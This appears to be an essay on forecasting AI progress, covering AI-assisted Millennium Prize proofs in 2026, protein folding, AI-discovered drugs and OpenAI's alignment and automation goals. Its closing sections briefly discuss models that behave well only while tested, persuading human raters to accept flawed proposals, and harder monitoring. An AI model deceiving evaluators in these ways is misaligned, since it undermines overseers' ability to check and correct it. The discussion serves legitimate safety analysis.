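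A statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland most. Hassabis said his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, so Mayland had to judge how far to trust him. Suppose a forecaster would give 70% for 2030 if the statement is reliable and 20% if it is empty. With a 40% chance that it is reliable, the forecast is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%, or 40%. Someone who never saw the statement might stay at 20%.

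Finally, Mayland did a "pre-mortem", imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. He might have believed too much hype, or overestimated how hard the problems were for AI. He thought the second more likely, because DeepMind was already using its AI on such work and the AI was not going to get worse. He settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The panel's medians for 2030 were lower, at 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. Mayland had expected others to give Hassabis's statement more weight.

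His 40% forecast was bolder than it looks because, on his reading, a solution must appear in a journal by the end of 2028 to be accepted by the end of 2030. He was therefore giving at least a 40% chance to an AI-assisted solution being published within about three years.

### Hassabis and the Clay president

In January 2025, Hassabis said that DeepMind, working with a team of mathematicians, was "close to solving" one of the problems and might need "a year or year and a half". Press coverage later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. In June 2025, Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of the problems.

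Bridson knew the problems and the published mathematics. As head of DeepMind, Hassabis could also know which problem his team had chosen, how much progress it had made and what the company's unreleased models could do. His listeners learned only that a project existed and roughly when he hoped it would finish. He also had a commercial reason to sound optimistic, so they could not easily tell how much of his confidence came from the work.

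Hassabis's estimate of a year and a half from January 2025 pointed to July 2026, and an AI solution to Navier–Stokes was announced two months after that. The estimate was very good as a date for AI solving the problem. But he had been talking about DeepMind's own project, and the solution came from OpenAI, so his private information may deserve less credit than the closeness of the date suggests.

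Other confident statements from the industry turned out worse. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", and judges it mostly false. It also lists Aidan McLau's 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which none did. Hassabis's statement described a particular project with a short deadline, which is a reason to give it more weight than a general claim about intelligence.

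Bridson has since changed his mind. He now expects some breakthroughs that scientists had thought were decades away to come much sooner, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, which cites the BBC.

### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had found a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow develops a singularity. One such case is enough to show that solutions don't always stay smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 autonomous agents ran on a model unavailable to the public, and that the result was checked in Lean. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) adds that the agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10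 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise, which puts the result between the fourth and fifth grades of contribution.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours comes to 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as a person would work in 440 years. This doesn't convert directly into human research, because the agents may have repeated one another's work. But a forecaster would have had to anticipate that a company would put centuries' worth of working hours into one problem in less than four days.

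A rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, published different but related results at almost the same time as OpenAI, according to RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»*. In November they announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. Globes reports complaints that OpenAI had relied on earlier researchers' work more than it acknowledged. A strict judge of FRI's question might doubt that the solution depended on OpenAI's agents if other people were about to finish.

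A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge also found that the Lean code does not verify the argument written in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore does not invalidate the Lean result, though it could slow journal publication.

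### From quasi-Riemann to Riemann

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The inputs where the function equals zero, called its zeros, control how irregularly the primes are spread. The hypothesis is that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2.

Mathematicians already knew that no zeros have real part 1 or more, and that none lie in a region just to the left of the line where the real part is 1. But this region narrows as the imaginary part grows, so they had not ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width beside the line. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that a zero-free strip exists, which is the "quasi-Riemann" result. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, whose reaction thezvi reprints, had thought that even a wider version of the old region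 would be a massive breakthrough.

The width matters because it affects the limit on the error in counting primes. If no zero has a real part above θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is wrong by at most roughly x^θ. The old region did not establish any θ below 1, but a strip of fixed width does, and the full hypothesis lowers θ to 1/2. For x = 10^20, ignoring smaller factors, the error is at most about 10^10 if θ = 1/2 and 10^18 if θ = 0.9.

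Alpöge announced the full proof on 20 November. In the letter that accompanied it, reprinted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he describes it as a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used for a related problem. In the related problem, curves over finite number systems take the place of the whole numbers. Stepanov's method works roughly as follows:

1. Suppose you want to show that a curve has no more than a certain number of points, N.
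2. Build a polynomial of degree D that is not zero everywhere but vanishes m times over at each of the points.
3. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even when repeated zeros are counted repeatedly, so m × N is at most D.
4. Therefore N is at most D/m, and a large m gives a strong limit.

(This version is simplified, since the limit in step 3 takes a little more work on a curve.) Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge had found a simpler "toy setting" that combined two ideas, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the zeta function. There, chains of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, could take the place of repeated zeros. Claude suggested using a chain of √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near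 the end.

The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, according to a New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The work took about six weeks. Alpöge's timeline begins with one of OpenAI's announcements of 6 October, so Anthropic's proof grew partly out of its competitor's release.

A person working without AI may have been close to a proof here too. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years and released an incomplete proof of about 900 pages on the same day. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, called it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was not fit to submit.

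On 26 October, OpenAI also announced a proof for a third problem, saying that a model had shown that Yang–Mills theory exists in the mathematical sense. The company is holding back the 1,147-page text while five physicists and mathematicians examine it. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) names the Nobel-winning physicist David Gross as the leader of the group, which includes Arthur Jaffe, a founder of the Clay Mathematics Institute. No Lean check has been announced, so the count of solved problems here stays at two.

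### How other forecasts compare

Forecasters on Metaculus had expected a longer wait. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI working independently will settle a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. With 14 forecasters, the median date was December 2033 and the chance before 2030 was 39%. With 17, the median was December 2035 and the chance before 2030 was about 27%. A few new forecasters can move the median by years in a group this small. The median is also not a forecast of when AI would first find a proof, because the AI must work independently and the proof must be published.

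Metaculus forecasts conflicted on whether anyone was likely to solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* closed before the events of 2026 with a community forecast of 58%. The page for another question, by the user isinlor (2020), shows a median of September 2031 for the next solution and a 25% chance of one before October 2028. The two groups of forecasters answered at different times and may have understood "solved" differently.

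Metaculus's forecast date for the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before the proof. Mowshowitz warns that many users do not update old forecasts, so forecasters' real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still far from 2026.

Terence Tao was also far off. Zvi quotes him as saying on about 16 October, ten days after the quasi-Riemann result, that the Riemann hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and suggesting "maybe 2050". *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, gives a firmer version, in which Tao thought AI companies were probably already putting all their resources into the problem but no solution could be expected before 2050. Zvi's version reads more like a guess than a forecast, and neither gives a probability that we could score.

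Tao may have been right about what the proof required, though he misjudged how long an AI and a mathematician would take to supply it. In March he had told Dwarkesh Patel that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that had been separate, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Joining Stepanov's argument to theta lifts sounds like such a connection.

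Understanding AI also reports that superforecasters interviewed by FRI gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. If they answered in late September, with five problems open and three months left, their forecast corresponds to an effort multiplier of about 12. That would be a large shift from the panel's view a year earlier, but still too small.

Some forecasts for earlier dates were too optimistic or about right. In the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked whether this would happen before July 2025, and the community gave it a 1% chance. The table shows scores for the forecasts that had both a probability and a deadline. A Lean-checked proof counts as a solution.

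| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, AI solution before July 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| McLau, solution by an o-series model in 2025 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Superforecasters, a further solution by the end of 2026 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

Claude's forecast was even lower. Asked how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". A half-life of 100 years gives 0.08% for 40 days, so Claude had roughly repeated the historical rate, as if AI made no difference. Giving equal weight to multipliers of 1, 10 and 100 on that rate would have produced 2.7%. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was overlooking the question itself as evidence, since people rarely ask about a 40-day window for a 167-year-old problem unless something has happened.

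### The bet between Litt and Schwartz

Daniel Litt lost a bet on the Riemann hypothesis, separate from his bet with Besiroglu. On 21 December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet him at even odds that there would be a proof by the end of 2026. Schwartz won $200 with 41 days left before the deadline.

At even odds, the bet was good for Litt if he thought the chance of a proof was below 50%. At the historical rate, the chance of a proof within two years was about 1.4%, which would have made his expected profit about $194. He could have put the chance at 1% or at 40% and still accepted, so we can infer little about his judgement from his loss.

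Mowshowitz points out that Litt could easily have hedged his bet. Suppose a prediction market had sold contracts for 5 cents each (an invented price) that paid $1 if someone proved the hypothesis by the deadline. If Litt had bought 200 for $10, he would have lost only $10 overall if a proof appeared and made $190 if none did.

Schwartz's side of the bet is more informative. Unless he was betting for fun, he thought a proof was more likely than not, when hardly anyone else did. But one correct bet can be luck, especially when many people are making long-shot predictions. For example, a writer called Myk published a story in July 2026 in which the Riemann hypothesis is settled on 21 November 2026, one day after the real announcement. The story also has somebody overturning Gödel's theorem the following February.

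### What forecasters could have known

The public had much more warning about Navier–Stokes than about Riemann. Besides Hassabis's statement, there was a publicly known approach to the problem. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* explains that mathematicians hoped to find a blow-up first in the Euler equations, which leave out friction, and then carry it over to Navier–Stokes. This approach worked in 2022 for a variant of the problem about compressible fluids such as air. DeepMind had also announced new solutions to fluid equations, though Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* said these were some distance from the prize problem. A panelist who followed this work in September 2025 had good reason to forecast well above 20% for 2030.

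The first signs of effort on the Riemann hypothesis appeared in August 2026. РБК-Україна's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів* describes an Anthropic employee without mathematical training who told Claude to try to prove it. Claude ran the attempt by itself for a day and a half, using 60 subagents and trying 650 ideas. It did not prove the hypothesis but produced another new result, which two of Anthropic's mathematicians confirmed. The failure to find a proof was only weak evidence that the problem was beyond the model, because the attempt had no expert direction and was much smaller than the Navier–Stokes effort a few weeks later. Also in August, OpenAI invited mathematicians to a meeting premised on AI becoming superhuman at mathematics, according to Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*.

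After 6 October the evidence was strong. An AI had replaced a region that thinned to nothing with a strip of fixed width, and several companies had the money and the motive to continue, so a forecast of 2050 or even 2035 put too little weight on public information. A high probability of a solution within the next six weeks would still have been hard to justify, because outsiders did not know that Alpöge had found his toy setting or how good the unreleased Claude model was. Most people also did not know about Masullo's draft, although he had shown it to other mathematicians months before.

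After the Navier–Stokes result, Andrei Sobolevsky, who heads a mathematics school at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, told RTVI that most or all of the other five problems might be solved within five to ten years. He allowed that it could happen sooner, saying he would happily toast his mistake if all of them were solved by New Year. The Riemann proof came sooner than his range might suggest, but it doesn't contradict his forecast, which was about when most or all of the five would be solved.

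### What two solutions say about calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. So an event with a 10% forecast can happen without anyone having made a mistake. Showing that the true rate is 20% instead of 10% would take around a hundred independent cases.

The 2026 solutions are not independent, because they came from two companies with similar methods, Alpöge worked on both problems, and the Riemann proof drew on an OpenAI release. Treating them as independent would overstate the evidence that forecasters were biased. In a hypothetical example, you think there is a 20% chance that a panel is so biased against AI in mathematics that events it gives a 10% chance really happen half the time. One such event multiplies the odds of bias by five, raising your estimate from 20% to 56%. Treating two linked events as independent would multiply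 the odds by 25 and raise your estimate to 86%.

Other forecasts also provide evidence of bias, however. In the same set of surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, but a model passed that level on the harder fourth tier in 2026. The superforecasters of 2022 had underestimated AI on the Olympiad and three benchmarks. These misses share causes with the Millennium ones, but they come from different years and partly different people, and all of them underestimated AI.

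Forecasts can have this kind of bias even if they are generally good. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A good average over a million questions therefore gives little assurance about forecasts in a small, fast-moving area such as AI mathematics.

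The official scores may not show the miss. If FRI follows Mayland's reading, its question for 2027 will resolve "no", because the two-year wait rules out Clay recognition of either 2026 proof by then. The median expert's forecast of 10% would then get an excellent score of 0.01 (lower is better), and Mayland's 2% would get 0.0004. Someone who had correctly foreseen both proofs and answered 90% would get 0.81.

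The median expert was probably thinking about when AI would find a solution, which it did less than a year after the survey, and not about when a journal would publish one. If the question was about publication, a solution would have had to appear in a journal by the end of 2025, within four months of the survey, and 10% would have been far too high.

The 2030 question will depend on journals and the Clay Mathematics Institute, since AI has already produced the proofs. A journal would have to publish one of them by the end of 2028, and the institute would then have to act quickly. If recognition takes seven years, as it did for Perelman, it will come in 2033. Scoring the forecasts again by the dates on which Lean accepted the proofs would therefore give a better guide to whom to trust about the next open problem.

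## What changes when answers are slow or hard to check?

The Lean community certified the Riemann proof within a day of its release. Testing a new drug takes years, and for some problems people don't agree on what a test would involve. A forecast for such a problem has to include both the time to find an answer and the time to confirm it.

### Search time and testing time

Let F be the date when someone finds the right answer, and suppose that testing it takes v years. If T is the date of a confirmed solution, then T = F + v, and

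P(T ≤ t) = P(F ≤ t − v).

If testing a solution takes v years, the probability curve for a confirmed solution shifts v years later. For a problem with a half-life of 100 years, an effort multiplier of 100 gave a 97% chance of a solution within five years. If the test takes seven years, a confirmed solution within five years is impossible, and the chance of having one reaches 97% only at year 12. A multiplier of 1,000 shortens the wait for a 97% chance to about seven and a half years, but no multiplier can shorten it to less than seven.

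The formula assumes that researchers test the right candidate first. Suppose instead that each candidate has a 10% chance of passing a one-year test. If researchers test them one at a time, they will need ten years on average. If they test 50 at once, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 99.5%, if the candidates succeed or fail independently. An AI might supply the 50 candidates in an afternoon, but researchers would still need funding for 50 tests.

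### Protein structure prediction

AI has already solved one famous problem whose answers come from experiments, which was to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does.

In 1973 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen set out the evidence that the sequence determines the shape. His best-known experiments used ribonuclease, an enzyme whose chain has eight sulphur-containing amino acids that bond in four pairs:

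1. He unfolded the enzyme with urea and broke the four bonds with another chemical. It stopped working.
2. He removed both chemicals and let the bonds form again in air. The chain refolded and recovered nearly all of its activity.
3. For comparison, he let the bonds form while the urea was still keeping the chain unfolded. Eight amino acids can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways, and this version had about 1% of the normal activity, roughly what random pairing would give.

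Anfinsen concluded that a protein's amino acid sequence determines its shape, which is the one with the lowest energy in the protein's normal surroundings. In principle, a computer could therefore work out the shape from the sequence. Nobody could tell from his evidence how long it would take to write the program, and it took 47 years. Trying every shape was impractical because even if each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, there would be 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, shapes to compare.

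From 1994, researchers measured their progress in predicting protein shapes through CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published, and give the contestants only the sequences. Assessors then compare the predicted shapes with the real ones. Their main score averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the correct position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). John Moult, a founder of the contest, regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

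For years the best scores on the hardest proteins stayed around 40. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored almost 60 in 2018, and its redesigned successor, AlphaFold2, scored 87 in 2020, with a median of 92 across all proteins. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023) also dates the success to 2020. A forecaster who extended the trend in 2016 would have predicted no solution. One who drew a line through the 2016 and 2018 scores would have predicted 90 in early 2022, which was close, though partly by luck.

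AlphaFold2 learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971. Experimenters had often spent months or years determining a single structure. AlphaFold2 also used large collections of protein sequences from many species. These sequences contain clues to a protein's shape, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein.

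The experiments were as slow as those in other parts of biology, but scientists had done most of them before DeepMind started. The contest then supplied new answers that nobody could have memorised and a score that everyone accepted. Together, the existing results, the new answers and the agreed score made checking fast enough to train an AI. Someone forecasting another scientific problem can look for the same things, and should add the time needed to build any that are missing.

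AlphaFold2 also shows why the wording of a forecast matters outside mathematics. It predicts a protein's final shape but not the steps by which the protein reaches it, and some proteins have no single fixed shape. A bet that AI would "solve protein folding" by 2020 could therefore have led to a dispute about whether it had.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to estimate how much very capable AI would speed up science as a whole. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, which needs planes as well. His list of what else research needs, or cannot get round, has five items:

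- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better predictor could see only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people all slow things down.
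- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects some of these limits to loosen. An AI could design an experiment on cells to replace one on animals, or help to build a better instrument. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of the progress in biology. Scientists had known about the natural version of CRISPR for 25 years before anyone turned it into a general gene-editing tool, so he thinks a shortage of cleverness caused the delay. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time and rarely all work at the first attempt.

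Amodei's forecast is conditional, since the 5 to 10 years begin only when such an AI exists. He thought that could be as early as 2026 but might take much longer. To get a calendar date, a forecaster has to combine this estimate with a separate probability curve for when the AI arrives.

People have criticised the estimate from both sides. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), expects slower progress because he thinks human failings, institutions and laws will hold it back more than Amodei allows. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks. The commenter is right that a bottleneck with no known way round is not necessarily permanent. But as with open problems, knowing that a solution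 is possible is little help in forecasting when someone will find it.

### A 12-year drug programme

Developing a drug can take up to 15 years, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). In an invented 12-year programme, discovery (choosing a biological target and designing a molecule to act on it) takes 4.5 years, laboratory and animal safety tests take one, trials in people take 5.5, and the regulator's review takes one.

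If AI made discovery instant, a 12-year drug programme would still take 7.5 years, so it would be only 1.6 times as fast. Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a more realistic example. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target and design the molecule in about 18 months, instead of the typical 4 to 5 years. The same saving would cut the programme from 12 years to nine.

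| Discovery | Total if testing and review take 7.5 years | Total if they take one year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 years | 12 years | 5.5 years |
| 1.5 years | 9 years | 2.5 years |
| Instant | 7.5 years | 1 year |

The last column follows Amodei, who thinks that about a year from end to end is realistic for a drug that works very well. If he is right, shortening the tests matters more than making discovery instant. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. To detect an average benefit of δ by the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 16σ²/δ² patients in each group, where σ measures how much patients vary. A benefit of 0.2σ requires about 400 patients per group, but a benefit of 0.8σ requires only 25.

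Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators cleared in nine months. But the trials also finished quickly because the disease was spreading fast, so enough unvaccinated people soon fell ill to show that the vaccines worked. For a slow disease, it may take years to show that even a perfect drug works. Amodei acknowledges this problem for ageing and suggests looking for a biological measurement that predicts its course. That measurement would have to keep predicting ageing accurately even after people started designing drugs to improve its value.

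Even when a drug has a large benefit, researchers still need to look for side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in one trial of zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, 61% of patients on the drug improved by at least 90% within 16 weeks, compared with 5% on a placebo. A few dozen patients would have been enough to detect that difference, but Takeda's evidence covers nearly 3,000.

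### AI-discovered drugs in trials

Most drugs that enter trials fail, so a forecaster also has to estimate how many will pass. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites US Food and Drug Administration figures. About 70% of drugs pass Phase I, which mainly tests safety and dose. About 33% of those pass Phase II, which tests for signs that the drug works, and 25% to 30% of those pass Phase III, which compares it with the alternatives in many more patients. Multiplying these rates gives a drug about a 6% chance of passing all three phases.

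AI-discovered drugs have done well in Phase I trials, but even there their advantage over other drugs is uncertain. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* describes a count by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 passed Phase I (about 87%) and 4 of 10 passed Phase II. Because these samples are small, the true rates could plausibly be from 68% to 97% for Phase I and from 12% to 74% for Phase II. The Phase I range includes 70%, the FDA's figure for drugs in general.

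*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, and AI seems good at designing such molecules. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on biology that nobody fully understands. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a less flattering explanation of the Phase I result from Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI programmes have worked on well-known targets and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

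Even if every drug passed Phase I, the overall chance of success would rise only from about 6% to 9%. Doubling the success rate in Phase II would raise it to about 13%. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to the next few Phase II results than to a long list of new molecules.

Several AI-discovered drugs have already failed. Bilodeau mentions a Verge Genomics candidate for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* adds that Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994.

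Rentosertib has taken longer to test than to discover. Discovery took 18 months, and the drug entered Phase I in 2021. In July 2026, Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib, Its AI-Empowered TNIK Inhibitor* (2026) announced a trial in 320 patients, who will each take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The trial couldn't finish before July 2027 even if every patient had started on the day of the announcement, and recruitment will delay the end date further.

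No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. Zasocitinib is the closest, with a decision due in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). But people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do.

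The FRI panel that forecast the Millennium problems also estimated what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. The median expert expected 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040, and the public expected 15%. LEAP notes that this is one of the few subjects on which superforecasters were more optimistic about AI than experts were.

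Some pessimists stressed how long approval takes. One wrote that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started Phase III. Takeda announced successful Phase III results for zasocitinib three months after the survey closed, so those trials must already have been under way. This expert either missed them or did not count the drug as AI-discovered. Optimists pointed to the Phase I results and to the chance that one very popular drug could dominate sales.

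In the 12-year programme, 7.5 years pass between discovery and approval. On that schedule, a drug approved by the end of 2030 must have existed as a molecule by the middle of 2023, two years before the survey, so the forecast for 2030 is mostly about drugs that were already in testing. In 2023, 67 AI-discovered drugs were in trials, mostly in the first two phases. At a 6% to 10% success rate, four to seven of them would eventually be approved. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year, so if those approvals were spread over five years, they would make up about 2% or 3% of the total. That makes the experts' 5% look reasonable, though the share of sales could differ a lot from the share of approvals.

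By the same arithmetic, the 2040 forecast depends on molecules discovered by mid-2033, and therefore on how good AI becomes over the next six years. This may be why the forecasts for 2040 vary so much: a quarter of experts gave 10% or less, and another quarter gave 50% or more.

The time sales take to grow adds a further delay. Sotyktu, a similar psoriasis drug from Bristol Myers Squibb, went on sale in 2022 with high expectations but earned only $291 million in 2025. Even if the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, the drug may hardly affect the 2027 figure. It could matter a great deal by 2030, since Takeda hopes for peak sales of $3 billion to $6 billion a year. Which 2030 forecast is most accurate may therefore depend on how "AI-discovered" is defined.

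### OpenAI's dates for alignment and automated research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than people. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run many copies of it to do the remaining work.

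The team lasted about ten months, until May 2024, when both leaders left and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. The four-year deadline is July 2027, so the original aim has not yet formally failed. But in September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach full AI self-improvement, and could not assume that progress in alignment would keep up. A forecaster in 2023 should have considered both the difficulty of the research and the risk that the company would change its priorities.

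OpenAI has since set dates for automating research in general. Its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

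OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports the October success rates given earlier, 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones. We can't tell from these rates whether the agents count as an intern, because the definition sets no required success rate and allows a human to step in. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the goal. Its claim may still be true, but two careful people could have disagreed about it.

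If the log-odds of success keep rising as fast as they did from March to October, the agents would complete about 92% of the tasks in each of these groups by March 2028. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, so the true trend may be slower. A system that reliably completes a day's work on request may also still be bad at choosing which work is worth doing. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents produced between January and August.

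Researchers who prepared GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Those working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

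The success rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so the time needed for checking matters. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take her three hours, the agent has a 46% chance of success, and she does the work herself if it fails. On average she still spends 97 minutes on the work, so the agent saves her time only if she can check its answer in less than 83 minutes.

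OpenAI has also been too cautious about dates. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Ten months later, OpenAI's own agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. So the company underestimated progress where a computer could check the answer, and probably overestimated it in alignment, where a computer can't. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they are a reason not to move a forecast date for alignment earlier just because the mathematical proofs came early.

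### Is alignment research easier to judge than to produce?

Leike argued in 2022 that people could hand much of alignment research over to AI. The core of the argument is:

1. In many fields, people can recognise good work that they could not have done themselves. Filling in a hard sudoku takes far longer than checking it.
2. If this is true of alignment research, people can train an AI by rating its proposals, and choose the best of a large number.
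3. Other AI systems can help with the rating, for example by pointing out flaws.
4. So an AI that is too weak to be dangerous could help to align a slightly stronger one, which could help with the next.

The argument works well for parts of the problem. Researchers can plant a known flaw in a model, for instance by training it to pursue a hidden goal, and see whether a proposed method finds it. They can repeat the test on many models, and the method's score does not depend on how persuasive the proposal was.

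Eliezer Yudkowsky and others object that nobody can yet recognise a full solution to alignment. Unlike sudoku, alignment has no agreed description of a finished solution. The obvious test is to use the method on a system more capable than people, but if the method fails, it may be too late to try another. Tests on weaker systems are safer, but a method can pass all of them and fail on a stronger system that behaves well only while it is being tested. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* observes that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

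Astronomy shows that experts can struggle to recognise a correct idea even when they have good data. In the interview *Terence Tao*, Patel points out that Copernicus's system, in which the planets move in circles around the Sun, predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred system. Johannes Kepler needed decades of Tycho Brahe's observations to find that the paths are ellipses, and Isaac Newton explained them about a century later. Anyone judging the two systems by their predictions alone would have rejected the better one. Tao thinks new ideas need "an equal amount of verification".

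Alignment has no equivalent of Lean, which can check mathematical proofs, so identifying good proposals depends on reviewers' judgment. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 alignment proposals, of which ten would work. If reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, they accept nine good proposals and 99 bad ones, so an accepted proposal has only about an 8% chance of working. If training on reviewers' ratings makes the AI better at persuading them, so that they accept half of the bad proposals, the chance falls below 2%.

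Judging a proposal may therefore be easier than writing one, as Leike's first step claims, and still be too hard to do reliably. The argument supports an early date for useful tools and for methods that researchers can test on existing models, but it gives much less support to an early date for solving alignment as a whole. Forecasts of a full solution also can't have a meaningful Brier score until people agree on what would count as one.

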